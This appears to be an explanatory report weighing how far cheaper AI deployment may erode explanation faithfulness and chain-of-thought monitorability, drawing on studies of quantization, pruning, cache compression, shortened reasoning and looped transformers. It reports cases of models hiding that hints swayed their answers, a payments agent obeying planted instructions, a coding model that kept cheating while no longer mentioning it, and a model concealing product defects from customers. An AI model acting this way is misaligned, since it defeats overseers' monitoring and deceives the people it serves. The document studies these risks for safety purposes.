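# How Much Loss of Explanation Faithfulness and Monitorability Is Acceptable in Deployed AI

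## What transparency can a deployed AI model lose, and why accept a loss?

Organisations that deploy AI models can reduce the cost of running them in several ways, some of which make it harder for people to see why a model acts as it does. For example, a hospital might be able to run a diagnostic model at a third of the present cost with about the same accuracy, but with explanations that match the model's actual decisions less often. The hospital has to decide whether to accept the cheaper version, as does a lender with a similar option for its credit-scoring model. A regulator may want to limit how much faithfulness either can give up.

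Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, produced something close to this in an experiment. They took Olmo3-7B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers, and trained it to reach correct answers in fewer words, which cut its reasoning by around 70 percent. They then had it predict diabetes from patient records. The original model in effect followed one rule. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99 percent of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. A version with shortened reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk. But it now answered yes only about half the time for patients with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter of the time for patients whose glucose was normal. A doctor who read one patient's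 explanation would have no way of noticing. (Diabetes was the worst of seven tasks. On a bank-marketing task, similar training made another model's reasoning a better guide to its answers.)

### Explanations and monitors

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but gives low income as the reason, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The paper also argues that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes, and that researchers should therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A cheaper model thus loses faithfulness relative to its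 predecessor, whose explanations may not have been very faithful.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used prediction. They showed other models one patient's record and the first model's answer, and asked them to guess its answer for a similar patient, once without its reasoning and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

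(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses improve from 70 to 85 percent correct, the reasoning has closed half the gap to 100 percent and scores 50 percent. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. But the three original models had averaged only 30 to 38 percent across all seven tasks.

A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own output. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*. One is a reason in plain language, such as "the applicant's debts are high for her income". The other is a counterfactual, a lightly edited version of the application that should get a different decision. Counterfactuals are easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can submit the edited application and see whether the decision changes. Wang and colleagues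 report a faithfulness rate, the share of examined explanations that were faithful.

A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers or acts, such as the lines where it converts a patient's lab values and rules out two diseases. The model writes this text to reach an answer, though people often read it as the model's explanation of itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working memory because, in the standard design of language models, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point, which gives an overseer something to read.

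The overseer is a monitor, a person or a second model that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both to detect specified behaviour. A monitor on a payments agent might block a transfer after reading "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which Korbak and colleagues give as an example of what models write when they fall for planted instructions. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect the specified behaviour from what the model makes visible, so it depends on both the model and the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French, where a monitor that can't read French fails even though all the information is visible.

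A monitor can be judged by its detection rate, the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, measured both by giving models maths problems that were too hard for them to solve without a clue, so any model that answered correctly must have used the clue it was given. METR's detector, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, caught 99.3 percent of the clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of honest solutions. Neither rate is informative enough alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply the detection rate by the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves alone, so that flagging everything scores zero and flipping a coin scores 0.25.

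The METR experiment also shows why a model can be monitorable without being fully faithful. METR imagines a model that claims to have seen a multiplication in a dream and then carries out, step by step, the arithmetic that the clue called for. The model gives a false account of where the answer came from, but its written arithmetic is more than enough evidence that it used a clue. In the actual data, models often failed to admit using the easiest clues, which they could exploit without any written reasoning, and the detector still caught 99 percent of those cases on average.

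A monitorability score applies only to a particular behaviour, so a high score for cheating on maths problems gives a hospital very little information about bias in diagnosis. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on a hard diagnostic task and looked at correct diagnoses that the models could not have reached without writing out their reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of these diagnoses, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. The figure is a lower bound because it comes from comparing runs with and without the patient's sex in the record. For example, if a model finds the right diagnosis in 60 percent of runs with that information and 45 percent without it, the information must have made the difference in at least a quarter of the correct runs that included it. A model that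 has to work out a clue leaves traces of the steps it took, but a patient's sex can influence the reasoning without ever being a step in it.

### Where the savings come from

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, which often cuts memory and arithmetic by a factor of two to four, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026). Shorter reasoning saves money because the model computes its chain of thought piece by piece, and each piece takes time. Reasoning without text hides some of that work. A looped transformer, for example, passes its internal state through the same layers several times without writing anything in between. A deployer can also monitor less, by checking fewer cases or using a weaker monitor, though OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that larger monitors, and monitors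 that reason for longer, generally detect more.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, does not always make the model faster. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that 4-bit weights cut the time to produce each token, a small unit of text, by a quarter to a half when a server handled few requests at once. The gain disappeared at 256 simultaneous requests, although that result comes from a single model. A busy hospital could therefore lose some faithfulness (a modest amount on average, according to Wang and colleagues) and save memory without gaining any speed.

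Deployers can also regain transparency by spending more on computing. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can roughly match a larger model reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". A deployer that runs the larger model at low effort avoids the tax but gives up the easier monitoring, whether or not anyone there thought of it as a decision about safety.

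### Safeguard or entitlement

Most writing on AI safety treats transparency as a safeguard. Korbak and colleagues call chain-of-thought monitoring an additional safety layer, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends it as one layer of defence among several. On this view, a loss of transparency is bad because it lets through problems the safeguard would have caught, and it can hurt people in two ways.

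One harm is missed misbehaviour. The payments agent obeys the planted instruction and sends the money, but no longer writes the line that would have revealed what it was doing. The other is misplaced reliance. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge given no explanation would at least know that she had none. Specialists can make the same mistake. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers that used chains of thought treated the technique as a way to make the model interpretable.

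If transparency is a safeguard, other safeguards can substitute for it. A hospital where a second doctor reviews every diagnosis can accept weaker explanations than one where nobody does. Losing some transparency can even be worthwhile. Korbak and colleagues allow that developers might accept slightly lower monitorability in return for a training method that made models behave dramatically better. Developers already face similar tradeoffs. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Mills (2026) wrote in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

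Some philosophers think this leaves out the person affected by the decision. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, introducing an interview with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, noted that banks, landlords and judges who use AI to refuse credit, housing or bail often give little or no reason. The person refused then has no reasoning to challenge. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to understand how an institution is treating you well enough to argue your own case. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people did not choose to join, and part of it is that protecting people's interest in self-advocacy imposes only a tolerable burden. A stricter version of the view drops that condition and holds that deciding someone's fate with a system nobody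 can explain is degrading in itself, and that a good outcome does not make up for it.

The two views disagree about a lender whose refusal letters give the true reason 95 percent of the time. Someone who sees explanation as a safeguard will judge the other 5 percent by their consequences, which may be minor. On the entitlement view, one refused applicant in twenty has received a false reason, and cheaper loans for everybody else do not compensate her.

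Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They may well be right about the general case. But a lender that gives applicants reasons is making claims about its own decisions, and the objection to false claims does not depend on a right to an explanation. The entitlement view also applies much more to faithfulness than to monitorability. An applicant can plausibly demand the real reason she was refused, but it would be odd for her to demand a particular detection rate, except as a means to being treated safely or fairly.

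### Three kinds of threshold

A limit on lost transparency can take three forms. A floor is the lowest level of transparency permitted, regardless of earlier levels. A margin is the largest permitted fall from a baseline, which is the model version or configuration used for comparison. A harm-based limit is set by deciding how much additional expected harm is tolerable, then working out what loss of transparency would cause it.

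A floor and a margin can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose the present model's explanations are faithful in 92 percent of cases and a cheaper model's in 86 percent. The cheaper model meets a floor of 80 percent but fails a margin of 3 points, because the drop is 6 points. The reverse happens if the present model is at 79 percent and the cheaper one at 78. The cheaper model is then within the margin but below the floor, as the present model already was.

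Someone who thinks applicants are entitled to true explanations will want a high floor, because the quality of last year's model makes no difference to the applicant. A margin makes sense when nobody knows what level is safe but people have reason to trust the system they already run. Neither accounts for how much is at stake in a given use, which is the reason to work from expected harm. If a monitor's detection rate drops from 95 to 90 percent, it will miss about one more dangerous error a year in a service where the model makes 20, and about a thousand more in a service where it makes 20,000. But this approach requires estimates of how often errors occur and how much damage each missed one does, and for new AI systems those estimates can be little better than guesses.

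Researchers have asked for years how much transparency is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg challenged the field to find a way to tell when an explanation method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. Five years later, Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from competing AI companies, universities and research institutes, wrote that it was "unclear what level of monitorability is sufficient" for safety in a given domain. They added that knowing a monitor's accuracy would not be enough to decide this. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again, and one that does well in ordinary tests may fail against an attacker, or a model, that is trying to evade it. They advised weighing monitorability together with the monitor's performance and the model's propensity to misbehave.

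That advice does not specify the level, and later work has not done so either. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that building a robust safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on this kind of monitoring would first require significant advances. The Frontier Model Forum asked for standardised evaluations in January 2026 but named no passing score. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) described monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases and reported evidence that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

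## How much does cheaper deployment reduce the faithfulness of explanations?

On average, quantization lowers faithfulness by a few percentage points. Some quantized models lose far more, and a deployer can't reliably identify them by their accuracy or memory savings. In a limit on faithfulness loss, the choice of test and the choice of what to average over therefore each matter about as much as the number.

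### How quantization works

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its input. Developers usually release them at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes. At 8 bits it takes about 14 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 7, which fits on many gaming graphics cards.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a limited set of values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, 8 bits can distinguish 256, and 4 bits only 16. Suppose a block of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7. A 4-bit version can place one value every 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 8 bits the values lie about 0.006 apart, and the error is at most 0.003. The software stores the position of the nearest value for each weight, plus a scale for the whole block, and converts these back to approximate weights when the model runs. Each error is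 tiny, but there are billions of them, and together they can change which answer the model gives when two were nearly tied.

Wang and colleagues tested three techniques designed to put rounding errors where they do the least damage. GPTQ goes through the model layer by layer and estimates which weights it can round with the least effect on the output. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the most sensitive weights, then scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision. The third, from the bitsandbytes software library, keeps unusually large values at 16 bits and rounds the rest. None of the three requires retraining, and none is designed to preserve explanations. Wang and colleagues suspected that explanations might suffer because training rewards models directly for good answers but only indirectly for faithful accounts of them.

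### The average loss

The study compared six open models with their 4-bit and 8-bit versions: Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B), and Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. The models explained their answers in words on three datasets: eSNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), HealthFC (whether health claims are true) and ECQA (commonsense questions). They also wrote counterfactuals for eSNLI, a dataset of news articles and a dataset of film reviews.

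Wang and colleagues used two faithfulness tests for the explanations in words. One, the biasing-features test, plants a hint in the prompt, such as "Suggested answer: A". If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation fails. If the hint doesn't change the answer, the explanation passes, however poor it is.

CC-SHAP, which needs no hint, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. If a model rejects a health claim mainly because of one sentence in the evidence, its explanation should draw mainly on that sentence too.

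For counterfactuals the test is self-consistency: the model judges its own edited version, and the counterfactual fails if the verdict doesn't change as intended.

Faithfulness fell by an average of 3.9 percent for explanations in words and 1.5 percent for counterfactuals. Automatic quality scores, which cover things like fluency and resemblance to human-written explanations, fell by up to 4.4 percent. Human ratings fell by up to 8.5 percent.

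The figure from human ratings is the largest but the least informative about faithfulness. Forty-eight native English speakers each rated 15 explanations for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. They could judge how convincing an explanation was, but could not see what had produced the answer. A fall in these ratings might even be useful if it makes people more wary of explanations that have become less faithful.

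Human raters are also expensive, so Wang and colleagues had three language models rate the same explanations. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with the human ratings. For example, 8-bit GPTQ lowered the human ratings of the trustworthiness of Qwen2.5-72B's counterfactuals from 4.30 to 2.92, while DeepSeek-R1's ratings rose from 2.20 to 2.73. The study compared only 12 model versions and could have missed a moderate correlation, but a developer could hardly rely on these judges in place of people.

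### What the averages hide

The following results are all from eSNLI. Each cell gives the score of the original model and then that of the quantized version.

| Quantized version | Biasing features (% faithful) | CC-SHAP | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ, 4-bit | 90.0 → 41.8 | 0.819 → 0.895 | 69.5 → 78.5 |
| Llama3-70B, bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 87.0 → 83.4 | 0.741 → 0.278 | 60.5 → 62.4 |
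| Llama3-70B, AWQ | 87.0 → 88.6 | 0.741 → 0.469 | 60.5 → 64.3 |
| Llama3-70B, bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 87.0 → 77.0 | 0.741 → 0.628 | 60.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.6 → 96.4 | 0.876 → 0.875 | 78.8 → 78.0 |

With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-14B became more accurate on eSNLI, but its biasing-features score fell by more than half. The share of cases in which a planted hint changed its answer without being mentioned in the explanation rose from 10 to 58 percent. The score also fell on HealthFC (from 94.3 to 49.4) and ECQA (from 88.8 to 30.6). The problem was limited to one combination of model and technique. On eSNLI, the same model scored above 90 with both of the other 4-bit techniques, and 4-bit GPTQ did not harm the 32B and 72B models.

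The score doesn't show whether the quantized model followed hints more often or just admitted it less often. Either would be a problem for a hospital, because patient records contain many hints, such as a referring doctor's first guess at a diagnosis.

But this version scored as more faithful than the original on CC-SHAP. Both results can be correct, because CC-SHAP measures whether a model draws on the same words of the input for its answer and its explanation, and a model can do this without mentioning that a hint changed its answer. For Llama3-70B, the two tests disagree in the opposite direction. Its three 4-bit versions lost between 0.23 and 0.46 on CC-SHAP, but on the biasing-features test two showed a small loss and one a small gain.

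A regulator that relied on CC-SHAP alone would therefore have approved the Qwen version whose explanations left out its use of hints. One that relied on biasing features alone, with a margin of 5 points, would have approved all three 4-bit versions of Llama3-70B. If the regulator added a margin of 0.05 on CC-SHAP, only the last row of the table would pass. Using both tests is safer but rejects models that may be fine, since nobody knows how much harm corresponds to a fall of 0.2 on CC-SHAP.

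An average can also hide large losses in particular versions. Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 3.4 points on the biasing-features test across 84 combinations of model, technique and dataset. Three of those combinations use Qwen2.5-14B with 4-bit GPTQ, and they account for more than half of the total loss. Without them the average would be about 1.6 points. In 23 combinations the quantized version scored higher than the original, and in nine it lost 10 points or more. A rule that allowed an average loss of 5 points would have approved quantization in general, including the worst version. A limit has to apply to the exact version that people will use, tested on the task they will use it for. Wang and colleagues recommend much the same, because they found the large drops hard to predict.

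A higher number of bits doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of faithfulness either. The 8-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama3-70B did worse than the 4-bit one on the biasing-features test on all three datasets. An accuracy check would at least have revealed the problem on eSNLI, where accuracy also collapsed. No technique was best on every measure: 8-bit GPTQ best preserved accuracy, AWQ the quality of explanations, and 8-bit bitsandbytes their faithfulness. Most deployers would choose a technique by accuracy, so they may not get the one that best preserves the quality or faithfulness of explanations.

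A modest net loss of faithfulness can combine a larger loss with a partly offsetting gain. On average, 8.5 percent of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful on the biasing-features test, while 4.7 percent went the other way. Someone who treats transparency as a safeguard can subtract the gains from the losses, but on the entitlement view the gains don't cancel out the losses.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

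Researchers could choose between conflicting tests more easily if they knew which explanations were faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) constructs such cases by editing what a model "knows", so that one version takes Rihanna to be a researcher and another takes her to be a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, and a good test should score it higher for the first.

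They tried seven tests, including CC-SHAP, on four tasks and two small models. None did better than chance across all tasks and models. On the fact-checking task, where the edits worked best, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher only about 55 percent of the time. The most reliable test, which checks whether an answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements. Tests that give only a pass or a fail did especially badly, partly because they often give both explanations the same result. Biasing features was not among the seven tests, so these results are not evidence for or against it.

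This makes a large fall on CC-SHAP hard to interpret. It could be a real loss of faithfulness or some other change in how the model processes its input. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, likewise found that two recent faithfulness metrics can disagree enough to change which explanations a developer would select as the most faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that existing methods don't suit self-explanations at all, partly because a language model's output can vary between runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence.

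The tests still have some use. The biasing-features score measures a specific failure that matters even without a perfect definition of faithfulness, and a developer has reason to worry about a model that hides the influence of a hint 58 percent of the time. CC-SHAP is harder to use this way because a lower score doesn't correspond to any particular event that could hurt somebody.

### Using a larger model at lower precision

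Where faithfulness is critical, Wang and colleagues suggest a larger quantized model over a smaller one at full precision. Their Qwen2.5 figures support this at roughly equal memory. The 32B model takes about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the 7B model about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. All three 4-bit versions of the larger model beat the smaller one on the biasing-features test on every dataset, by between 0.6 and 4.6 points. (The larger model still does more than four times as much arithmetic, so it may well be slower.)

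*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives the rule some independent support, since it found that faithfulness improves with model size within each family. But there is at least one bad exception, the 14B model with 4-bit GPTQ, which scores less than half as much on eSNLI as the 7B model. Larger quantized models also don't consistently write better explanations than smaller full-precision ones, even where their explanations are more faithful.

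### Other ways to make a model cheaper

Pruning removes parts of a model altogether. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, which relate each word to the others, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used outside software to explain the models' answers by estimating which input words mattered most. To test these explanations, they deleted those words and measured how far the model's confidence fell. A large fall means the words did matter.

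Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B barely changed its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions, from 82.1 to 82.0 percent, but cut the faithfulness score of its explanations from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, the score was 0.342. A developer that tested only the model missing four layers would have been wrong to assume that the model missing one layer was at least as faithful. Some of these swings may come from changes in the model's confidence, which affects the score. The explanations still matched human judgements of which words were relevant about as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to notice the change.

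A deployer can also compress the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text and can take up a lot of memory when the reasoning is long. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) tested ten methods that discard parts of this cache and one that quantizes it to 2 bits. An uncompressed model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned through each problem, then wrote out a solution using a compressed cache of that reasoning.

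On competition maths, 4.3 percent of the uncompressed model's correct answers came with reasoning that was not fully correct. That share rose to 65.5 percent with SnapKV, a method that discards part of the cache. Usually the model stated the right answer first and then gave an unsupported argument for it. Accuracy also fell, from 67 to 50 percent. On graduate-level science questions, however, another discarding method kept accuracy at 58 percent while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose from 42 to 90 percent. Quantizing the cache did much less damage. The share was nearly unchanged on maths, at 4.5 percent, and rose to 55.5 percent on science.

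Flawed reasoning isn't quite the same as unfaithful reasoning, since a valid argument can also misrepresent how the model got its answer. The compression was also deliberately severe, with room for only 256 tokens of the reasoning. When Ai and colleagues compressed the cache throughout the process on a smaller set of maths problems, SnapKV's accuracy fell from 57 to 27 percent, and none of its correct answers had flawed reasoning. A deployer would have noticed that damage from the accuracy alone. A model judge in this study agreed with a human auditor on 94.6 percent of 400 outputs. Model judges seem better suited to checking whether an argument is valid than to guessing how trustworthy people will find it.

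The evidence is thinner and less direct for distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can match its teacher's predictions without acquiring all of its other properties, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which students kept their accuracy but lost the teacher's structured patterns of reasoning. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how closely students replicate their teacher's reasoning, but this differs from faithfulness because a student could reproduce its teacher's explanations perfectly while reaching its answers in some other way.

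There is stronger evidence on training models to reason more briefly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied three such training methods to three models at several target lengths, for 15 settings in all. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of them, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, giving different answers to the same question on different runs. Even an honest explanation can't predict an answer that varies at random. Changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (0.46). In one setting, a model's faithfulness score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent even though its reasoning became 65 percent shorter.

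This suggests an easy first check for any compressed model: ask it the same questions ten times and see whether its answers have become less stable. If they have, that is a good reason to expect less faithful explanations, though passing the check wouldn't prove that the explanations are faithful.

Quantization may also save deployers less than they expect. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that aggressively quantized models often reach the right answer partway through but keep reasoning instead of giving it, which makes their reasoning longer and their final answers less accurate.

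### Frontier models

These compression results all come from open models with at most 72 billion weights. The best evidence on commercial models comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the prediction-based score that Lewis-Lim and colleagues later used. The paper tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer releases have since overtaken. The models' explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap to perfect prediction.

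They also counted explanations so misleading that all five predictor models guessed wrong. GPT-5.2 gave such explanations in 7.7 percent of cases. In one case, it chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

For users of commercial models, cheaper deployment often means picking a smaller model from the same company, and the results for faithfulness are mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave highly misleading explanations more often than the larger Claude Opus 4.5 (8.8 against 6.4 percent), but Gemini 3 Flash gave them less often than Gemini 3 Pro (5.8 against 7.8 percent). Faithfulness rose steadily with size among the open Qwen 3 models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among proprietary models, so the advice to prefer a larger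 model may not apply to them.

The biasing-features test may not carry over to more capable models either, because planted hints sway them less often, so they pass more often whether or not their explanations have improved. Anthropic acknowledged in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The prediction-based score avoids this problem, but Mayne and colleagues used it to compare different models. To show what compression does to a frontier model, someone would have to test the same model before and after. The company that compresses the model has both versions, but outside researchers can usually test only the one it serves.

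## How much does cheaper reasoning reduce monitorability?

Training a model to reason in fewer words modestly reduces monitorability, and developers can recover some of the loss with further training. Moving the reasoning out of text and into the model's internal states could reduce monitorability far more. But most evidence on internal reasoning concerns what such models could do, and there are few direct measurements of how much less monitorable they are.

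### Shorter reasoning

Developers can reward a model for brevity during training, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did in *Monitorability Is Trainable* with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model answered each graduate-level science question eight times. If all eight answers were right, those longer than the median lost some of their reward, and the longest lost all of it. If any answer was wrong, length did not affect the reward.

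After 200 training steps, the median chain of thought had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two grades, so reasoning with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 2 scores about 2.8. The average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

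Monitorability fell only 8 percent when the reasoning was shortened by two-thirds, but accuracy fell too, from 50 to 44 percent on science questions and from 78 to 59 percent on competition maths. The missing text can also matter. In one physics problem, the compressed model's reasoning mentioned that an atom could decay through several intermediate states, then covered only one of them.

A length penalty probably reduces monitorability more when the model has less text to spare. A reward for the reasoning text conflicts with the reward for the answer if no text that satisfies the first can describe the computation that earns the second. For example, when models had to keep track of a series of coin flips, a length penalty led them to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret. Requiring all reasoning to be in capital letters would cause no conflict, because the model could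 still describe everything it did. A reward for sound reasoning steps may even improve monitorability. In training on the coin-flip task and a coding task, monitorability fell under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others, as this classification predicted.

Developers can apply this classification before training. It may also explain why Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that shorter reasoning lowered faithfulness in most but not all settings, since a penalty that only removes repetition creates no conflict.

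Reasoning can also become harder to read without becoming much shorter. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that frontier models sometimes drift away from standard English. OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the excerpts it published from some misbehaving agents' reasoning. Some researchers deliberately train models to reason in extra symbols that have no meaning in any human language. This "abstract" chain of thought uses fewer tokens, but a monitor that reads English can learn little from it.

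### Restoring monitorability by training

Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the compressed model. Their method rewards reasoning that tells a reader which answer is coming. The model produces several chains of thought for the same question, each with its own answer. For each answer, the software calculates how probable the model finds it after its own chain of thought, and how probable it is on average across all the chains in the group. The reward is

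[log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability across the group)] ÷ length of the answer

Suppose an answer has a probability of 80 percent given its own reasoning and 40 percent on average. The reasoning evidently contains information about the answer, so the model receives a reward. If both probabilities are 40 percent, the reward is zero.

Two additions make this harder to game. The training concentrates on the less informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its score only by improving those that were already good. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from using words with private meanings. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn what any particular monitor is designed to detect.

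| Test questions | Monitorability before and after compression | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 → 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 → 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 3.87 → 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The repair was incomplete and worked best on science, the subject of the training questions. It's also unclear how much of the repair required such an elaborate method. Although rewarding length did much worse in their other experiments, Anwar and colleagues got competitive results here by simply rewarding the compressed model for writing more. A developer may therefore be able to recover some monitorability by letting the model write a little more.

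The repair did not reverse one side effect of compression. After an adjustment for length, the compressed model followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 6.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.2 percent for the original. Both rates are low, but Davies and Bearman consider this kind of control a likely prerequisite for a model to deliberately undermine its own chain of thought, so developers should probably test for it after compression.

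### Losses with other causes

Monitorability can also fall for reasons unrelated to cost. Training can affect what a model writes in its reasoning, for instance by penalising the model whenever a monitor flags it. The model may then keep misbehaving but stop mentioning it. Anwar and colleagues applied their method to a small coding model with this problem. The share of its cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The model also cheated in 27 percent of cases, down from 86, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

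They had more success with a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects after training on documents about monitoring. The detection rate for its remaining deceptions rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent.

Greater capability can also reduce monitorability, because a stronger model needs to write down fewer steps. The technical writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. No one takes Sol's shorter output as evidence that it is hiding something. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

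A margin for losses caused by savings should therefore be based on a comparison between two versions of one model that differ only in the saving. If a company's new model is cheaper, smarter and differently trained, comparing it with last year's model mixes the effects of all three changes. A floor avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what caused the loss.

### Looped transformers

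An ordinary language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and passes this through a stack of, say, 60 layers, each with its own weights. The last layer's result determines the next token, which the model adds to the text before starting again at the first layer. Later layers can send their results back to earlier ones only by writing a token, so long reasoning has to pass through the text.

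A looped transformer relaxes this restriction. It might run the first 15 layers once, the next 30 twice and the last 15 once. After the 45th layer, the model feeds its internal state back into the 16th without producing a token. The final layers produce the next token only after the second pass. The model therefore does 90 layers of computation with the weights of 60.

Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself remove the chain of thought. The model still writes one, but does more computation before each token. The danger is that it may then need fewer written steps. Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, which the company described as substantially less monitorable than its predecessors.

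Kahn wrote that studies had found looping gives the same performance with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but did not name any. Several studies from 2026 suggest that these figures are far too high. Running 30 layers twice takes as much arithmetic as running 60 different layers once, so the direct saving is in memory for weights. A model that runs its whole stack twice needs half as many weights as an ordinary model of the same depth, and one that runs it ten times needs a tenth as many. Those are savings of 50 and 90 percent, so somebody may have mistaken a saving in weights for a saving in computing power, though this is only a guess.

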